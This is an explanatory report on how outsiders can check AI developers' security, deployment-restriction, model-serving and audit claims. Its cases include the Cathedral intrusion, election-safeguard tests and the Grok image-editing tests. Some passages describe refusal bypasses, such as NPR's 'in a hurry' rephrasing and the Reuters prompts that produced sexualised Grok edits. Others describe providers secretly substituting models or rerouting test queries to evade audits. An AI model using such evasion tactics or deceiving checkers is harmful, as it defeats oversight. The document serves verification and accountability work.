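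The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Cathedral described the intrusion as a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and had not disclosed everything it did in the systems. Cathedral said it had accessed only the minimum data, in line with good research practice.

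Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's product depends on customers' trust. The Washington Post therefore asked an outsider, Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos said that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

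Both companies agree that the intrusion reached sensitive business systems at Anthropic through its suppliers' software, but this doesn't show whether the weights were safe. Neither company has described a route from those systems to the weights, but Cathedral says it limited what it accessed, so it may have stopped before finding one. Its failed direct attempts to reach the weights are mildly reassuring, but only Anthropic has described them, and a foreign intelligence service could spend far longer trying.

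The incident also provides some evidence about how well Anthropic detects intrusions. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," Anthropic said, adding that it cut off access the same day. "Some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest, or at least hadn't flagged it by then. Anthropic also said it had found no sign of other intruders using the same flaws, but that is weaker evidence if the monitoring can miss this kind of activity.

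Anthropic could support its statement about the weights without publishing its defences. An auditor could check whether Cathedral reached any account or IT tool able to reset passwords, install software or approve access on the systems that store the weights. The auditor could then search those systems' logs for the days of the intrusion. If the auditor found no such account or tool, and the logs were complete and showed nothing unusual, outsiders would have much better grounds to believe that Cathedral had not reached the weights.

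Even then, an intruder could have learned something valuable from the Slack messages. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that research secrets, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Yildirim mentions a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. Such a device could record plans for a new model. A developer can therefore protect its weights as promised and still lose much of what a competitor would need to build a similar model.

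## Checking deployment restrictions and which model is served

Outsiders can test a deployment restriction more directly than the security of model weights, because failures appear in the product. If a chatbot should refuse a request and doesn't, any user can save the answer. But a restriction may apply in a company's app and not through its API, and the model that answers may not be the one the customer chose. A checker therefore has to record the model and how it was accessed for every test.

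### Planning a test

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) contains a promise that is precise enough to test. When users ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots on Claude.ai, its consumer service, Claude displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. A checker could test this promise, or a limit on age, region or use, in five steps:

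1. Write down what should happen and what would count as a failure. A chat about registration with no banner is a failure here, even if the answer is accurate. A wrong answer with a banner isn't.
2. List the access routes: the website, phone apps, free and paid accounts, the API, other companies' clouds, and products with the chatbot built in. Mark the ones that the promise covers, and report the others separately.
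3. On each route, use a new account, leave the settings alone and start a new chat for every request. Earlier messages and saved memories can change an answer.
4. Mix in similar requests that the rule allows. Otherwise an outage, or a chatbot that refuses everything, could look like a working restriction.
5. Repeat the same requests on fixed dates. Each time, save the full answer, the time, the route, the country, the account type and the model name on display.

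To check an age limit, an adult can register test accounts with different birth dates, after getting permission if the company's terms forbid false details. This tests how the service responds to a stated age, but not whether it detects a child who claims to be an adult.

To check a regional limit, an outsider needs a tester in the country with a local internet connection and payment card. The wording of the company's claim also matters, because a company can truthfully say that it doesn't sell a model in China while people there buy access from someone else. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 without the official regional limits. They found 187 academic papers that used these services.

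A system's answers can change between two test dates even if the developer hasn't changed its rules. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* followed chatbots through the 2024 US election season. Fortune (2025) reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news, though the researchers could not establish the cause. If the answers to the allowed requests in step 4 also changed, the cause is probably broader than the restriction.

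### What 300 clean tests show

The calculation for deleted test chats also applies to deployment restrictions. If a restriction fails on 1 per cent of requests, 300 independent tests have a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding no failures, so 300 clean results give about 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests approximates this upper bound, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

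The tests have to be independent of one another and typical of the requests the checker cares about. Asking one question 300 times mostly tests how the system handles that question. Three hundred different questions sent from one account on one afternoon may all go through the same version of a filter, which the developer could replace the next day.

The bound is also a poor guide to how well the restriction holds against people trying to evade it, because they rephrase a request until something works and need only one success. A restriction that fails on 0.5 per cent of requests would pass a 300-request test with no failures about 22 per cent of the time, but someone who made 300 attempts would get through at least once about 78 per cent of the time. Someone who learns from each refusal will usually do better, and can share the prompt that worked.

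In April, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 single prompts in Anthropic's test of its election rules. Half of the prompts were harmful requests, so by the same calculation the model probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests of that kind. But when Anthropic simulated longer conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence campaigns, the model responded appropriately only 94 per cent of the time.

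A checker should report results for ordinary and adversarial requests separately, because a combined failure rate would depend mostly on how many of each kind the testers chose to ask. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, separated them in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It put 15 ordinary voter questions and, for each state, five adversarial prompts to the default consumer models of six developers.

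### The dispute over Claude's voting answers

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results from a project that had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close US election races. The prompts were common searches that Google suggests to users. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 per cent contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

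McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies in that story. Anthropic said that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said a separate check had found Claude's API and web answers comparable.

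Both statements could be true. Anthropic's April post describes three features that could make Claude.ai differ from the API. One is a banner, which an accuracy test would miss because it doesn't change the text of an answer. Another is a set of instructions on political neutrality, added to every Claude.ai conversation, which wouldn't obviously correct a wrong deadline. The third, web search, could correct one. Anthropic found that two of its models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms. If IFPG called the API without search, Claude would have had to rely on what it learned in training.

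The date of the comparison also matters. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to add state-specific voting information to Claude.ai later in October, using data from the nonprofit Democracy Works. A comparison of Claude's web and API answers from early October would not cover that later version of Claude.ai. ChatGPT had a similar feature by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

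Companies made the same objection in 2024, and reporters responded by testing the consumer products. For *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Proof News put six voting questions to each of four chatbots. Meta AI and Gemini sent users elsewhere for voting information, as their makers had promised. ChatGPT and Claude never linked to the sites that OpenAI and Anthropic had named, and Anthropic blamed bugs that had delayed its feature. Some of their answers were better than the API's. Both chatbots correctly warned, for example, that Texas restricts campaign clothing at polling places. The access route therefore affected accuracy but didn't explain the missing links.

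A paired test would settle the 2026 dispute. The testers would ask 300 voting questions by three routes on the same day: a new Claude.ai account with default settings, the API as IFPG used it, and the API with web search turned on. Election officials would write the correct answers in advance, and graders would score Claude's answers without knowing which route each came from. The testers would record banners separately. They would agree with Anthropic beforehand on what "comparable" means, such as error rates within five percentage points of each other.

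Using the same questions on each route makes the comparison more precise. Suppose Claude.ai and the API disagreed on 45 of the 300 questions, and each was right on about half of those. The margin of error on the difference between their error rates would be about 4.4 percentage points, just small enough to support IFPG. With different questions on each route and a third of the answers wrong, the margin would be about 7.5 points. If instead Claude.ai was right on 60 questions that the API got wrong, and wrong on only 10 that the API got right, Claude.ai's error rate would be about 17 points lower and Anthropic's objection would be correct. The third route would show how much of that difference came from web search.

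NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots which candidates to support in New York races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, all five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative voter. If NPR had stopped at the first reply, it would have recorded only refusals.

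Anthropic replied that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that people rarely ask for such advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.01 per cent of US conversations included requests for whom or what to vote for, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. These figures come from one week in September, so they probably understate demand closer to the vote. On Election Day, more than 5 per cent of US conversations were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The rarity of a request affects how many people a failure reaches, but it has no bearing on whether the safeguard works.

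### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

In January 2026 xAI faced an international outcry because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Fortune (2026) reported that on 9 January Grok told users that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The limit applied to Grok on the social network X, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the separate Grok app still made images for people who didn't pay.

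X announced further measures on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X promised "the Grok account" would stop letting users alter photographs of real people to show them in skimpy clothes. That account replies to posts on X, so this promise doesn't cover the separate app. X also said it would block such images in places where they are illegal, including the UK.

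Journalists then tested several routes. The table combines accounts from Diciu at the broadcaster LBC, from TechSpot, and from the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which reported the Reuters test.

| Tester | Access route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, after the 14 January announcement | Separate Grok app | Made clips of clothed women stripping to bikinis, which the testers could post on X |
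| The Verge, after the 14 January announcement | X's apps or the websites, in the UK | Still edited real women into sexualised poses |
| Reuters, 14–16 January | Grok chatbot, in the US and UK | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| Reuters, 27–28 January | Grok chatbot, in the US and UK | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |

The Guardian and Reuters results mainly show that the promise was narrower than it sounded. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images, while the chatbot still produced them. The Verge's result is better evidence of a broken commitment, because X had said it was blocking these images in the UK. TechSpot describes a refusal message that UK users received, so the block may have worked on some routes and not others.

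Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the people shown had not consented. Because the reporters were the subjects, they could test the restriction without creating an unwilling victim. They didn't ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly identical requests, so the restriction was technically feasible.

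Grok's success rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two batches, but with so few attempts the drop could be chance (*p* is about 0.10). The reporters also couldn't always tell why an attempt failed. Only seven of the 24 failures came with a message that the request was inappropriate. In others, Grok gave a generic error, didn't respond or drew a different person, so counting every failure as a refusal would overstate how well the safeguard worked.

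xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Neither xAI nor X said what, if anything, had changed between the two batches. The UK regulator Ofcom called X's announcement a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

### Testing whether the named model is answering

The results of these tests apply only to the model that gave the answers. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or by running a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to use less memory. It may also redirect traffic for operational reasons, which could explain why NEAR AI's service answered a DeepSeek request with a Qwen model.

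The obvious ways to check which model is served are unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family and developer when asked, but rarely their size or whether they were quantised. Hidden instructions often got them to claim another name. Full-precision and quantised versions scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. One large model scored 78.2 per cent on a widely used knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 per cent when quantised. Programs trained to tell the versions apart by their writing did no better than guessing.

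A provider can also cheat by sending well-known benchmark questions it recognises to the real model and everything else to the substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise and reroute specially constructed test queries in the same way, so a checker should use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

When a model's weights are public, the checker can run a trusted copy and compare it with the service. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers. It takes each answer from the service and has the trusted copy calculate how surprising each token is, meaning how low a probability the copy gave it. The score for an answer with *L* tokens is

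*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>t</sub> − *H*<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub>²)

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the surprise of token *t*, *H*<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise the model would expect at that point, σ<sub>t</sub>² is its variance, and the sums run over all *L* tokens. Text that the model wrote itself should usually score near zero. A score above 3 suggests that something else wrote the answer.

Honest providers also differ from one another because each chooses how randomly the model picks words. This choice shifts all the scores together, while substituting another model some of the time produces a few unusually high ones. *API-TAIL* therefore adjusts for the shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count is higher than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

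The developers tried this on 26 real services that they judged honest. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent, and a test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the claimed model. The table shows the results when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and a substitute answered 10 per cent of 200 ordinary requests.

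| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different developer | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model on different services, so the substitute's settings can determine whether the test works. Even when the previous release on the developer's platform answered a quarter of the requests, the test caught it only 7 per cent of the time. *API-TAIL* also treats several levels of numerical precision as legitimate, so the test isn't designed to catch a provider that quantises a model. Still, the test did much better than adapted versions of two earlier tests, which never detected a 10 per cent substitution under the same conditions.

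A checker should confirm an alarm before accusing a provider. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, twelve monthly tests of an honest provider have about a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeating the test with new prompts soon after an alarm would rule out most false alarms.

Recomputing the answers can detect smaller changes. But running the same prompt again doesn't work, because models choose words partly at random and different hardware and software produce small numerical differences. Cai and colleagues removed the random choice and compared the outputs of two small models with those of several API services on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly. Comparing token probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but in March 2025 several services, including Anthropic's, did not provide them.

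*DiFR* (2025) deals with the randomness by having the provider and the checker use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices. The checker can then predict almost every token and treat small numerical differences as noise. Within 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly separated correct outputs from those of a model quantised to 4 bits (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The provider has to cooperate by using the agreed seed, and the checker needs the model's weights.

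Cryptographic proofs could let outsiders verify a model's output without its weights, but they are still far too slow for a chatbot. In one run recorded in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), producing and proving a single piece of output from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours. Verifying it took 46 seconds without the weights. The proof checked five of the 163 chunks of the calculation, so a provider that falsified one chunk would go undetected about 97 per cent of the time. Swapping the whole model should affect far more chunks.

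For a closed model such as GPT-5, the checker has no trusted copy and has to use the developer's API as the reference. Zhang and colleagues did this with three of the shadow APIs. They sent carefully chosen questions to 24 endpoints, each offering one model through one reseller, and compared the answers with fingerprints of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

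The poor scores show that the resellers' services differed from Google's, but the cause could be a fault or a changed setting rather than a substituted model. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is better evidence of substitution, though the match isn't certain and doesn't show intent. The failures also make regional limits harder to check. A reseller's offer of GPT-5 in a blocked country doesn't prove that the block has failed, because the reseller may be serving a different model.

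Comparing a served model with a reference can't show that the developer itself serves the model it names, because the reference comes from the same company. A checker can compare the developer's API with its app or with another company's cloud, and repeat the comparison over time. But if every route used the same substitute model from the start, these comparisons would not detect it.

### When the developer discloses the switch

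Some developers openly send requests to a different model. Anthropic explains on its help page for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 that automated checks examine every request, and that a weaker model may answer most requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes similar switching for Opus 5 and 5.5. The main difference from secret substitution is that a customer who reads the notice knows a different model answered.

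Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with one hidden safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that it limited the model's usefulness for AI research. According to WinBuzzer (2026), it changed the answers to requests that looked like attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Researchers objected that the safeguard could distort their evaluations. Someone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research at the time could have unknowingly published a score for a deliberately weakened version.

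Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. A copy of its statement posted by frb1, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, adds that the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. A hidden safeguard could also be narrower, with very few false positives. This helps ordinary users, but hiding the safeguard leaves evaluators unable to tell which answers it changed.

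Visible switching can still affect harmless work. When Anthropic announced the redeployment of Fable 5, it acknowledged that a new classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. An evaluator who sends 500 programming tasks to Fable 5 and sees 60 switch notices has tested Fable on only 440 of them. The evaluator should report both the score on those 440, which describes the model on the tasks it was allowed to answer, and the score on all 500, which describes what a customer gets.

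Checking that every switch produces a notice is harder. The checker could request several hundred answers each from Fable 5 and the weaker model by name, using similar harmless tasks, and train a program to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such programs were about 80 per cent accurate at distinguishing larger from smaller models in one family. At that accuracy, a single answer is weak evidence. But among 100 Fable answers that came without a notice, the program's normal errors would lead it to attribute only about 20 to the weaker model. If it attributed 60, the checker would have good reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation. The test could still miss a safeguard that alters Fable's answers without switching models, because those answers might not resemble the weaker model's.

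## Reading or commissioning a third-party audit

Outsiders can test a system only through the developer's interface. A third-party auditor can also examine stored data and source code and interview staff, though usually only as far as the developer allows. Everyone else has to rely on what the auditor publishes to judge whether the system does what the developer says.

### What to look for in an audit report

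Suppose a supplier answers a customer's question about deletion by sending a 90-page audit report. The favourable opinion near the front matters less than these details:

- **The claim.** "The company has a deletion policy" is much easier to satisfy than "the company deleted prompts within 30 days".
- **The systems and dates.** An audit of the API that ended in June doesn't cover the consumer app, or a model released in July.
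- **The access.** The auditor may have read documents, watched an employee search a database, or searched it alone. If the company chose the records, it could have left out the bad ones.
- **The tests.** Reading a deletion rule is a weaker test than looking for a record that should be gone.
- **The exceptions.** These are the cases where a control failed. An auditor can give a favourable opinion and still list several.
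- **The payment.** The company under audit usually pays, and the auditor may hope for next year's contract.
- **The editing.** The company may have had the right to change, redact or block the report.

A few exceptions are normal in a large system, and an auditor who reports none may not have tested much. It is more worrying if the report doesn't mention access or editing, and the customer should ask about any such omission.

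### What certificates and reviews cover

Companies often list several kinds of assessment together on a security page, although they answer different questions.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | What someone checking a retention promise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the company had designed suitable controls as of one date | Evidence that the controls worked |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Confirmation that the auditor tested deletion |
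| ISO 42001 certification | How the company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and reviews itself | A test of stored data |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers can break into listed systems in a limited time | Evidence of what the company's own staff and software keep |
| Code review | What one version of a program does | Proof that this version is running, and its settings |
| Safety review | Whether the evidence supports a conclusion about a model's risks | Usually a separate audit, because few safety reviews examine customer data |

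An accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I opinion covers a single date, so a company that introduced a 30-day deletion job on Monday could get a good one for Tuesday. For Type II, the accountants would also sample several months of the job's records. Only the security criteria are compulsory, so a company that leaves out the confidentiality and privacy criteria can have a clean Type II report from accountants who never looked at deletion. The report may also exclude suppliers, such as the cloud company that stores the data, and it lists the controls that customers must operate themselves.

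ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Each certificate covers a stated scope, which may be one product or business unit. A company could follow the standard and still decide to keep prompts for five years. Certification is evidence that the company has a process for making such decisions, but customers may dislike the decisions.

### Reviews of Google's and WhatsApp's private AI services

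Google and Meta both had security firms examine their private AI services and publish the results. NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute between April and September 2025, including its overall design, the frontend code, the ledger's cryptography, and the relay that hides users' network addresses. It found that an attacker who studied the timing of the relay's traffic might, under some conditions, link a request to a user. Google considered this a low risk because many people's requests overlap. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation system that could let an attacker disrupt the service. Google was working on fixes at the time of the report.

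NCC Group's overall conclusion matters more than these flaws. The consultants judged that the design protects users' data well from a malicious employee, but that Google as an organisation could still decide to expose it. A patch can't remove that risk, because Google makes the TPUs, runs the servers and decides which software they accept.

Before launch, Trail of Bits examined Private Processing, Meta's system for WhatsApp features such as message summaries. The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider could have used them to run extra code without changing the measurement. The virtual machine also trusted an unmeasured description of its hardware, which the operator supplied. The attestation reports contained no fresh value from the user's device, so an attacker who had once stolen a server's keys could have kept using an old report. Meta fixed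 these flaws.

WhatsApp's service isn't necessarily less safe than Google's just because its flaws sound more alarming. The auditors examined different parts of different systems, and an audit before launch is supposed to find serious problems while they are easy to fix.

Both reviews also left things out. NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute before Google announced that the system would store users' context, so a customer who cares about that feature needs the newer audit results Google published in September 2026. In WhatsApp's case, researchers other than Trail of Bits described the weakness in how Meta's system ties attestation evidence to a connection. A clean retest after an audit shows that the company fixed the flaws the auditor found, but other researchers may find more.

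### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. In October and November 2026 it published three documents about Anthropic. They concern model risks, not customers' data, but they show how much a company's control over evidence can affect what readers learn.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes to the review after Anthropic's feedback.

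The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So although Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, people who read only Anthropic's public report could have overestimated the monitoring.

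The November work was more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

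Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but described this judgment as substantially uncertain.

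Other people left out some of these qualifications when they reported the result. In its summary, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR had given it as a range of values that would not surprise its team, based partly on judgment and on evidence the public can't see.

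METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The report also includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. This helps readers see where they have to trust METR, but it doesn't let them check its reasoning. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redacted evidence beyond what it noted in the text.

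METR also compared Anthropic's public August report with the private version. According to Brinsa, the public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

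The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to an early warning threshold in the company's own safety policy. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the published assessment that it had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected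 from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had also argued that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, and said the company would therefore let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied after METR's assessment that he agreed with many of its conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

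Anthropic's explanation is a plausible reason for hiding a training method, but readers can't judge whether it justifies every redaction. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence would reduce that reliance without publishing anything that helps a competitor.

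Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under terms announced on 15 October, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can no longer block them from publishing their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The 20 October review came out after this announcement but under the older terms, so readers should check the terms in each document.

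### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues, who graded audits by how well they guard against error and deception, proposed four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the audit involves | Where it stood in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that depends heavily on what the company provides | About the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | A longer audit with more internal access and more checking of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
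| AAL-3 | An audit strong enough to address deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that should hold up even against determined deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment lasted long enough to fit the lower half of this scale. It does not protect against deception, because Anthropic could decline requests and METR worked from Anthropic's own records. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic falsified those records.

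One objection to audits this deep is their cost. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer one main question at one company. If checking four commitments at each of six developers took as long per commitment, the work would occupy about 15 people for a year. Large developers could easily pay for this, but a small one might struggle, and there may not be enough qualified auditors. Auditing data deletion should be quicker than estimating research speed, because the auditor can use ordinary database and accounting methods.

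Independence is harder to arrange. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also says that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. METR also acknowledges on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens.

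These ties didn't stop METR from publicly criticising Anthropic's August report. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published both the original review and an updated one so readers could compare them. But Gyges' point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss those supervisors.

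More access doesn't help an auditor much without a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are rushing to "verify" and "audit" the risk of losing control of AI before companies make standard claims that evidence could confirm or refute. This objection applies much less to a promise about how long data is kept, because an auditor can search for a particular record after a particular date.

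### Attestable Audits

Even a good audit can be useless to customers if the developer has the auditor test one model and then serves another. Publishing the hash of the tested model is only a partial answer, because customers of a closed service can't compute the hash of the model answering them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a system in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes the comparison:

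1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The developer and the auditor check the TEE's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, test program and questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE retrieves this statement and hashes the weights that the developer loads. If the hashes differ, it refuses to run the model.
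5. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt and the answer to the model and its score.

If a developer changes even one weight after the audit, the hash changes and step 4 fails. The developer could still serve the altered model on an ordinary machine but couldn't produce the signed statement for that model's answers, so the check only works if customers' software requires the statement. It also catches honest mistakes, such as a technician deploying the wrong version.

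The 2025 prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, reduced to 4-bit precision to fit in memory, and ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor, inside the enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Main processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
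| GPU, no enclave, higher precision | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the prototype's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure is too low because it compares the GPU with the ordinary processor, without the added cost of the enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The audit itself would still be affordable. At the prototype's speed, 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 23 hours and cost under $9. The difficulty was serving every customer at that price, which step 5 requires.

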